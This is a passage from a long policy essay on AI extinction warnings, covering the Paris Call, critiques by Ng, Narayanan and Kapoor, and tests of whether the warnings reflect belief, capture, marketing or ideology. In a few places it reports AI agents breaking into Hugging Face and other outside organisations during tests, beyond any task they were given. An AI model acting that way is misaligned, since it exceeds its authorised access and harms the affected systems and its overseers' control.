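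The Paris Call is closer to Altman's request than to Bengio's. Its signers promised common methods for evaluating advanced models, early warnings about serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that there are no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Six countries signed at first. A version on the Dutch government's site, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine, including Britain and Japan, probably because the declaration remained open to new signers.

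Between 2015 and 2025 the demands grew from research to disclosure, testing, slowdown and prohibition, but later demands were not always stronger. The pause letter of 2023 asked for more than the Paris Call of 2026, mostly because of who was signing. Campaigners and academics can demand a ban without having to carry it out, while governments and companies expect to keep the promises they sign, or at least to decide for themselves what those promises mean.

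### The case for waiting, or for different rules

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning project, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be real one day but was too remote for anyone to do useful work on it. Russell answered that companies were already trying to build human-level AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's comparison was a stronger argument against detailed laws than against research, since housing rules for Mars written in 2015 would probably be wrong. It also assumed that advanced AI was far away, which progress in AI has made much harder to believe.

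Ng later made an argument that does not depend on the danger being far off. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that legislators should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, whose maker cannot guarantee whether it will drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. This argument works well for tools that do nothing until somebody uses them, but less well for agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them, so a law regulating uses would have come too late.

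Early regulation can also leave bad rules in place permanently. An article in Lawfare about Amodei's policy views objects that many American bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, with definitions that may not fit future models. For example, if governments had made the pause letter's limit permanent, developers could not now train some models small enough to run on a laptop, because those models outperform the original GPT-4. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above $10^{26}$ calculations. Since then, developers have also improved results by letting models reason for longer when they answer, and a training threshold does not count that extra computation.

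Legislators can reduce this danger by setting expiry dates or letting an agency update the definitions. Early rules can also be short-lived. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. But companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it, particularly if it burdens smaller rivals, which is how regulatory capture can begin. The Lawfare article notes that Amodei himself repeatedly asks legislators to spare small companies that are not building the most advanced systems.

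Open models are the hardest case because a developer who publishes a model's weights (its connection strengths) cannot switch off other people's copies. A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy would effectively ban open models. Critics feared that the first version of California's 2024 bill would do this, until its sponsors limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The Paris Call has a similar limit, and its signers included Hugging Face and Mistral, which depend on open models. Open models let independent researchers study how AI works, and they keep other countries from relying entirely on a few American companies.

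However, the inability to recall an open model is also a reason to check it before release. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own online service can withdraw the service the same day, so acting too late does more harm with open models than with closed ones. Restricting open models also does more harm than restricting closed ones. Which harm matters more depends on how dangerous the model is, so it makes sense to apply strict rules to the most capable models rather than to all open models.

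In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against restricting who may build AI. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. In their view, licences and bans on open models would be hard to enforce, since the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and costs keep falling. They add that such restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies. One failure or theft could then affect everyone, and few people outside those companies would have experience of defending against it.

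They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Phishing, in which criminals send messages to trick people into revealing passwords, shows the difference. An AI model asked to write a polite message to a bank's customers often cannot tell whether the request comes from the bank or a thief. An email filter can check the sender and the suspicious link, and it works whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Governments can similarly fund work to find and fix software flaws, and strengthen defences against epidemics. These measures also help against human criminals, and they don't require an agreement with China.

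Pessimists reply that nobody could recover once an AI had permanently taken control. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a takeover is unlikely, partly because nobody would give important work to a system that had not proved reliable in less important work. The break-ins of 2026 count against this argument, since the agents got into outside systems that nobody had put them in charge of. But the break-ins also support the case for resilience, because a well-defended computer can keep an agent out whatever its goals are.

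A government could both pay for better defences and require companies to test their models and report incidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The conflict between the two sides is over licensing and prohibition, which would keep some people from building AI at all. The drawbacks of those measures are justified only if the danger is large and resilience would not protect against it.

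### Which calls came too early

The 2015 research letter looks timely, because research was cheap and some of what researchers learned from weak systems carried over to strong ones. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two attempts looked better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. Amodei had therefore helped to show that alignment research on very simple systems could be useful, which is a good reason to doubt his comparison with bacteria.

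The regulator Musk proposed also looks like a better idea now than it did in 2017. It would have had five years to hire experts before ChatGPT came out, though it might have spent those years on self-driving cars. Binding technical rules would have been a mistake in 2017, because the transformer had been public for only a month and hardly anyone foresaw what it would lead to.

The call for a pause was probably premature. Systems somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 turned out not to be catastrophic, and a six-month pause would have ended long before the agents of 2026 existed. The signers' other requests look much better in hindsight. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI. If governments had started on audits and on tracking computing power in 2023, they might have had some of those tools by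 then. The *Science* paper of 2024 looks best in hindsight because it called for testing and conditional rules before the serious incidents happened, though no government has tried its automatic triggers.

It is too soon to judge the prohibition. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which makes a rule about superintelligence more urgent than it was in October 2025. But legislators would still have to define a system nobody has built, and identify it before its developers finished training it.

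The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against the people who wanted early action. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% over a decade and spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first three years without one would still be 97%. The lack of a catastrophe is stronger evidence against anyone who was confident in 2023 that one would come within three years.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides. They were warnings that people survived and could learn from, as those who wanted to wait had expected. Evaluators moved into the leading companies within months, and the companies accepted more outside scrutiny without any new law. But nearly all of this was voluntary, and the companies kept racing. Amodei said AI was moving too fast, and Anthropic released its next flagship model two months later, on the day of the Paris Call.

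## Belief, money or ideology: testing the explanations

Amodei calls for a slowdown while his company keeps racing to build AI, and many critics conclude that such warnings must serve some other purpose. They suggest the warnings might win rules that hurt smaller rivals, advertise the product, or draw attention away from present harms. Other critics accept that the pessimists mean what they say, but blame their fears on the ideas of a small, well-funded community.

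These explanations concern a person's reasons for a belief, its causes, or the motives for voicing it, and a critic could be right about any one of these and wrong about the other two. Reasons are what the person would say in defence of the belief. Hinton's reason for worrying is that digital systems can share everything they learn. Causes are whatever produced the belief, which may include friends, employers and moods. One cause of Hinton's worry was the progress of language models, which surprised him. Motives are what the person hopes to achieve by speaking. Hinton says his motive is to warn people.

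### When motives matter

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is weak evidence for a chemical structure, but later experiments confirmed the ring. Likewise, if AI companies had invented the extinction story to raise their share prices, that would not change whether Carlsmith's six premises are true.

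Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's premises, but outsiders cannot check what Coxon heard executives say in private or how Hubinger arrived at 10%. The value of such testimony depends on how much more likely the person would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is real. An independent expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% if it were not, so this expert's warning should raise the estimate to about 17%. An executive who profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 75% if it were not, so the executive's warning should raise the estimate only to about 6%. An employee who would lose a fortune by speaking might warn 30% of the time if the danger were real but only 3% if it were not, so the employee's warning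 should raise the estimate to 34%.

A motive to exaggerate can make testimony about a danger almost worthless, but that doesn't make the testimony evidence that the danger is unreal. Even a sincere witness is no more useful than a liar if they can't tell a real danger from an imaginary one. Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, makes this point about Coxon and Hubinger in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. Karpf is sure that they believe what they say, but sees no reason for anyone else to believe it.

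Each of the proposed explanations makes a prediction that somebody could check:

| Explanation | If it were the main one, we should find that |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | People with nothing to gain share the fear, and some accept losses because of it |
| Regulatory capture | Companies that warn of catastrophe lobby for rules that burden smaller rivals |
| Marketing | The warnings come mostly from people with AI to sell, and flatter the product |
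| Distraction | People who warn of extinction neglect present harms or resist action on them |
| Community or ideology | The fear is rare outside a few connected groups |

More than one can be true at once. A locksmith's warning about burglars may be honest and also bring in customers.

### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. Their 143 emails produced 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 of the signers, and others answered in writing.

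Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Most wanted to reach the public, regulators or the developers themselves. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line" of it. Another signer hadn't read all of it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought it asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but expected its famous signers to attract attention.

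Only a few interviewees shared the letter's concern with extinction. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count, but report that a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. One exception, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Others feared misinformation, scams using cloned voices, people's attachment to chatbots, or the growing power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called releasing systems that nobody understands "bad engineering", and asked people to imagine running a railway on the motto "move fast and break things". He was also angry about how companies treat the low-paid workers who moderate online content.

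Some answers were closer to the pessimists' argument. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, repeated Wiener's worry that a machine will pursue the objective it has rather than the one people should have given it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, feared that there might be only one chance to get something right with AI. Both could hold these views without believing that extinction is likely.

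This is a small sample of people who chose to reply, all of them signers except one retired Microsoft executive, so it can't show how common each concern was among the letter's tens of thousands of signers. People also tend to describe their own motives kindly, and these interviewees approved how the paper presented them. But the interviews do show that not every signer was a pessimist. Campaigners who count every signer as a believer in extinction are wrong, as are critics who treat the letter as the work of a single ideology.

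So few of the interviewees expected extinction that the study provides little evidence about whether people who do expect it are sincere. Better evidence comes from people who risked or gave up money. Kokotajlo risked his equity, and Coxon gave up a well-paid job. Karpf points out that Coxon would probably have another job in AI safety within a week, which makes the sacrifice smaller than it looks. But new jobs in that field seldom include shares in a company worth nearly a trillion dollars.

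### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and profiteers can support the same law. In the American South, Baptists wanted to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because they profited when their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it.

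Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies, applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect a few large companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October, Andrew Ng similarly told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit Ng's account.

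David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

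If these accusations are right, the companies that warn most should also have fought for strict rules. Their record on some of the main proposals is mixed:

| Proposal | In favour | Against, or seeking something weaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Act, 2022–2023 | Not a cause that leading developers championed | OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system | Law in 2024, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
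| American licensing agency, 2023 | Altman of OpenAI | IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI | No agency |
| California's safety bill, 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | The governor vetoed it |
| Letting American states regulate AI, 2025 | Anthropic | Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz backed a ten-year federal ban on state rules | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
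| California's disclosure law, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted federal or European commitments to count instead | Law |

OpenAI fits the prediction only in 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Google and Meta have mostly opposed binding rules, and may well have done so because less regulation was in their interest.

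Anthropic fits the capture explanation better because it both warns of catastrophe and supports legislation. However, the laws it backed would do little to hold back small rivals. California's 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the heaviest duties in the 2025 law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic would have had to comply while a start-up would not. Legislators may lower those limits later, or successful start-ups may eventually reach them, but a company planning to crush small competitors would have had more direct ways to do it.

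The companies' political spending is also divided. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz. Stan describes groups backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz that set out to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them (*What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Bond and McDaniel attribute the heavy spending to rival visions of the future within the industry (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, 2026).

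Ordinary lobbying has grown as well. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports another jump in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. These totals show that the companies want influence, but not how much they spent on passing laws or stopping them.

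### Would a slowdown be a cartel?

The capture charge became more plausible in September 2026, when Amodei asked for help with laws that make it hard for competitors to cooperate. Sacks, by then chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also rejected any approval process that would replace product liability. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) supports going ahead with safety talks but likewise calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

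Suppose the three leading companies agree not to train a larger model for a year. Each saves billions of dollars on computing, none has to fear that the others will overtake it, and customers keep paying for last year's models. Both a cartel and an honest safety agreement would produce these benefits, so we can't infer a company's motive from the fact that it asks for such an agreement. The terms would be better evidence. A safety agreement doesn't need to fix prices or stop newcomers from catching up, and it should let outsiders verify what the companies are doing.

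Sacks told the companies that they could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it, but antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. He could reply that each company is free to slow down alone, but the companies' complaint is that any company that does so will lose to the others.

Karpf's suspicion is almost the reverse of Sacks's. Karpf thinks people in AI safety don't want governments to intervene and would rather let wise industry leaders police themselves. This is a reasonable worry about the September accord, but it is wrong about many pessimists. Yudkowsky has called for an international ban that governments would enforce by military strikes if necessary, and Bengio has asked the UN Security Council for licensing. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) more usefully criticizes Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators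 to bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Anyone can check whether a proposal includes penalties without guessing at its author's motives.

People who accept the warnings also have reason to worry about capture. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, warns that industry could steer safety rules to its own advantage. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the forum post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that he had seen little sign that supporters of regulation had considered how capture might make an existential catastrophe more likely. For example, a captured regulator might certify a dangerous model as safe, and others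 would then be less likely to check it.

In Yandle's story, the bootleggers would have profited from the Sunday ban whether or not the Baptists were right about drink. His model can explain why a law has the provisions it does, but it is irrelevant to whether the danger is real.

### Danger as an advertisement

Warning that a machine could end the world implies that it is very capable, so a warning can also be a boast. OpenAI gave critics an early example in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote short passages of text, for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, but a cautious company that had simply overestimated the danger would have done the same.

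The marketing explanation is most plausible when the audience is investors. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, a figure that makes sense only if AI can do a large part of the world's work. An investor who believes it can may find talk of superintelligence exciting even when it comes with a risk of death. The explanation is less plausible for customers. A bank wants powerful software that follows instructions, and Anthropic's pessimists say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it will follow them.

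The marketing explanation also fits some warnings better than others. General talk about godlike machines flatters the company building them. But Anthropic told customers about a fault when it announced that its models had broken into real organisations and that it judged their behaviour misaligned. An advertiser would have had little reason to call the behaviour misaligned. The company could have said, as LeCun did, that the agents had only followed instructions.

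The warnings also do not come mostly from people with AI to sell. Yudkowsky was giving them before there was a product to sell, and Bengio was not running an AI company when he began. Marketing could still influence how often executives repeat a belief they already hold. Karpf suggests something like this by calling the hype a by-product of sincere warnings.

### Distraction as a motive

Some critics think the industry talks about extinction to keep people from discussing plagiarism, surveillance or working conditions. The warnings could have that effect even if nobody intends it.

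Most of the interviewed signers of a letter about losing control of AI talked mainly about present harms. This counts against the idea that warnings of extinction are meant to distract from those harms, at least outside the companies. Bengio had campaigned on bias and automated weapons before he began warning about extinction. The companies do resist some rules about present harms, but they usually argue that the rules would slow innovation or help China, and rarely that extinction matters more.

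Proof that AI companies warn of catastrophe for financial gain would have to resemble the evidence against the tobacco industry. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", and lawsuits later made the memo public. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable document from an AI company. The tobacco companies also followed the more usual strategy of denying that their product was dangerous, whereas telling the public that a product may kill everyone is an unusual way to avoid regulation.

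In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball offers an explanation that doesn't require a conspiracy. He argues that technology companies spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and now seem to believe it themselves. Journalists then treat the inventors as authorities on humanity's future, which is a fair description of how some interviewers treated Coxon and Hinton. But Ball also presents the extinction story as one that the industry imposed. The companies may have spread the idea, but Turing, Wiener and Good were worried before there was an AI industry.

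### Alexander's three replies

In October 2026 Scott Alexander called the capture, marketing and distraction explanations all "clearly false". Alexander is a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in the dispute too.

Alexander's first reply is that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites the latest AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of whom he describes as academics with no company affiliation. In the survey, 72% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority. This is a strong objection to any purely financial explanation, because a professor with no shares in Anthropic gains nothing when its value rises. But he doesn't show that these experts are "just as worried", because he doesn't compare the answers of academics with those of company employees. Such a comparison would also be easy to misread, since a worried person might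 either join Anthropic or refuse to work there. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton had worked at Google for ten years before he resigned.

Another limit of the reply is that two groups can say the same thing from different motives. Independent professors could be sincere while executives repeated their warnings for profit, which is what Andreessen alleged.

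Alexander's second reply is that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, so the companies could not have caused their beliefs. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman published an essay that described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He followed it with another that called for regulation.

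People's beliefs about AI may have influenced their financial stakes in it, rather than the reverse. Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful has reason both to fear it and to invest in it. We should therefore expect many people who run AI companies to fear AI, even if money has never changed anyone's mind.

Early sincerity does not rule out later self-interest, though. It is good evidence of how a person came to a belief, but much weaker evidence of why they voice it today or prefer one remedy to another. Altman wanted regulation in 2015 and licences in 2023, but opposed mandatory approval in 2025, when OpenAI had far more to lose from a delay. He may have changed his mind for honest reasons, such as concern about China. Still, his proposals have shifted in a direction that would serve his company's interests, while his stated fear has stayed much the same.

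In Karpf's view, Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can never be aligned, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. This shows that Anthropic's need for money limits what Amodei is willing to do about the danger, but not that he invented it, because he believes that a careful company has to stay in the race, which is expensive.

The third reply is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that calls its own technology a threat to humanity gives prosecutors, legislators and protesters something to quote. If the aim was to escape scrutiny, the strategy has failed. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI itself had called a "warning shot".

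However, companies often do foolish things, and a strategy can work for years before it fails. Talk of danger may have helped AI companies recruit idealistic researchers and raise money while regulation was still remote. The reply is most convincing against the capture explanation, since the warnings have encouraged many demands that the companies oppose. It is least convincing against the claim that the warnings are marketing to investors, who have kept putting money in. Even Sacks no longer describes the fear only as a strategy. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic," which implies that the fear is sincere.

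### Effective altruism and its money

LeCun attributes the warnings more to ideology than to money. He told *Fortune* that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He called the movement "super toxic", according to Constantin, and said that its followers inside AI companies suffer from a "paranoia" that leads them to make bad decisions.

The ties he has in mind are real, and most are on public record. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism and is now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. As part of the arrangement, the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to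 Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela is now married to Karnofsky and is Anthropic's president. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long paid for work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

The same foundation has supported much of the research on how likely a catastrophe is. It has funded AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, and it employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report. A reader who distrusts effective altruism therefore has reason to scrutinize much of the evidence on both sides of the debate.

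The money did not necessarily decide the conclusions, since some of the funded work supports sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament produced the superforecasters' low estimate, which sceptics often quote. Thorstad wrote an early version of his case against the singularity hypothesis at an Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy funded. The money has more clearly influenced which questions researchers ask. A foundation concerned about extinction will pay for surveys about it, but O'Donovan and colleagues found that few researchers named extinction when they could name any worry.

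Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, but LeCun also says that Amodei keeps his distance in public while being "totally into it". That claim about Amodei's private views is an inference. MIRI's 2014 summary counted him among the movement's members, but that doesn't show what he thinks now. Even if he is an effective altruist, that would be little evidence that his warnings are wrong, just as effective altruists' funding of malaria nets is no evidence that malaria is harmless.

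In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice to work on it, win a prize for an essay about it, and take a job with people who followed the same route. Members carry shared assumptions into companies, universities and government.

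This would explain how a group could become too confident. People who doubt the argument drop out, and those who stay hear mostly from one another. But new fields often grow this way, including ones that turned out to be right, so this pattern alone does not show that the community is mistaken. It may explain part of the gap between an insider's 80% and the typical researcher's 5%, but it can hardly explain the 5%, because most AI researchers are outside the community and many of those Field surveyed did not know its terms.

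Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* drew complaints from within the movement. One commenter regretted the movement's "all-too-close ties to the AI industry", and another blamed the AI safety community for creating the race. If they are right, the movement's connections may now conflict with its fears, since people who own shares in Anthropic, or have friends there, have a reason to be lenient with the company.

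### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) made a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, supporters of the first four look forward to technology that transforms humanity or spreads intelligence through space. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live far in the future.

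Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that they descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their account, the movements' vision of utopia drives the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. They think this attempt is already harming people, and that it is unsafe in principle because engineers cannot properly test a system that has no defined purpose. They prefer tools built for specific tasks.

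Some of the history is well documented, including the roots of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments in the extropians' mailing list. But the descent from eugenics is weak evidence about whether the arguments are sound. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and scientists still use their methods because they work. The descent would matter if an argument about AI relied on a hidden eugenic assumption, but a critic would have to identify that assumption. The claim that a machine has a reason to avoid shutdown doesn't seem to rely on one.

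The bundle is also too broad to explain pessimism. Gebru and Torres attribute both the fear of superintelligence and the enthusiasm for it to the same ideas, so those ideas can't explain why one believer joins MIRI and another builds data centres as fast as possible. Many pessimists also came to the subject from outside the community. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had long careers in ordinary academic AI, as did Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in Beijing who co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks. Bengio heard the argument from Krueger, so the community had some influence on him, but ChatGPT did far more to change his mind.

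Gebru and Torres's objection to systems without a defined purpose does not depend on this history. Some pessimists hold a similar view, and Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is one attempt to act on it.

### The same test for sceptics

LeCun runs a company that is building an alternative to language models, and investors have less reason to fund an alternative if language models are about to surpass humanity. Andreessen's firm profits when AI companies grow quickly. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Ng has founded AI businesses and sits on Amazon's board. All four would lose money under some of the rules pessimists want. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would also discredit these reassurances.

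Alexander's second reply applies to sceptics too. LeCun dismissed the fear of an AI takeover for years before he founded his company, so the company did not cause his opinion. He was then the chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving away its models and opposed rules that might have stopped it from doing so. That job did not necessarily shape his opinion either, but it gave him a reason to voice it often.

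Academic critics seldom have shares at stake, but they do have reputations. Marcus is known for doubting neural networks, and Pinker for books defending human progress. Either would be embarrassed to say that the pessimists had been right, as Yudkowsky would be to say that everything was going to be fine. Researchers who work on bias also compete for money and attention with those who work on extinction risk.

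People who know the subject well and have nothing at stake are hard to find. The superforecasters had no company or movement to defend, but some of them had barely followed AI. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought little about the danger were probably impartial too, but they had not examined the arguments. Although the two groups answered different questions, the median estimate in each was far below Kokotajlo's and far above LeCun's.

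## What extinction warnings do to the public, the industry and policy

A warning can do harm even if it is true, as when a shout of "fire" in a burning theatre starts a fatal stampede, and a false alarm can do good if it reveals that the exits are locked. So critics who say that talk of extinction mainly spreads alarm could be right whether or not AI is dangerous. They usually argue that the warnings distract people from present harms, frighten them to no purpose, help the companies, or discredit later warnings. The evidence is best on distraction, and it mostly contradicts the critics. There is much less evidence on the other claims.

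### Distraction from present harms

The first footnote of the March 2023 pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Four of the paper's authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. They supported some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, the letter drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. An article in the magazine Undark adds that warning of a hypothetical threat demands less of executives than dealing with existing harms, but the warnings could distract people whatever the motive.

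Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick the most striking results afterwards and present them as predictions. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics.

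Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested. Without the correction, chance alone would make three or four look significant at the usual 5% level.

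| Rating | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the last row, which narrowly missed significance. The fall disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger sample of 4,800 people. That study's margin of error allows a fall of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect is possible but a large one is not. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

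However, reading five headlines differs from following the news for three years. People can also rate two dangers at 9 out of 10 without giving anything up, but a legislator who spends an hour on extinction has one hour less for bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on treating AI as human, similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

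Laws passed since 2023 don't suggest that legislators forgot present harms. The European AI Act bans social scoring, restricts facial recognition and sets duties for developers of the most powerful models. In 2025 the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and it had passed no law on extinction risk by then. Both legislatures might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but critics would need evidence for that.

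It is harder to judge whether the warnings divert research money. A foundation that pays for work on extinction might otherwise have bought malaria nets, so ending its grants would not necessarily help anyone who studies bias. Governments' AI budgets are a better place to look for diverted money. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and could have given that money to the regulators who handle today's complaints.

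*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) analyses the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Supporters of this argument point to effects such as more investment in AI and more prominence for technology executives. The paper considers whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reject the claim that such talk caused the investment, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They take the point about executives more seriously, since executives who resist regulation and offer to police themselves could well distract people. They also accept that a warning can distract if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and openly plays down current harms, so a good deal depends on how it is worded.

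### How far the warnings persuade

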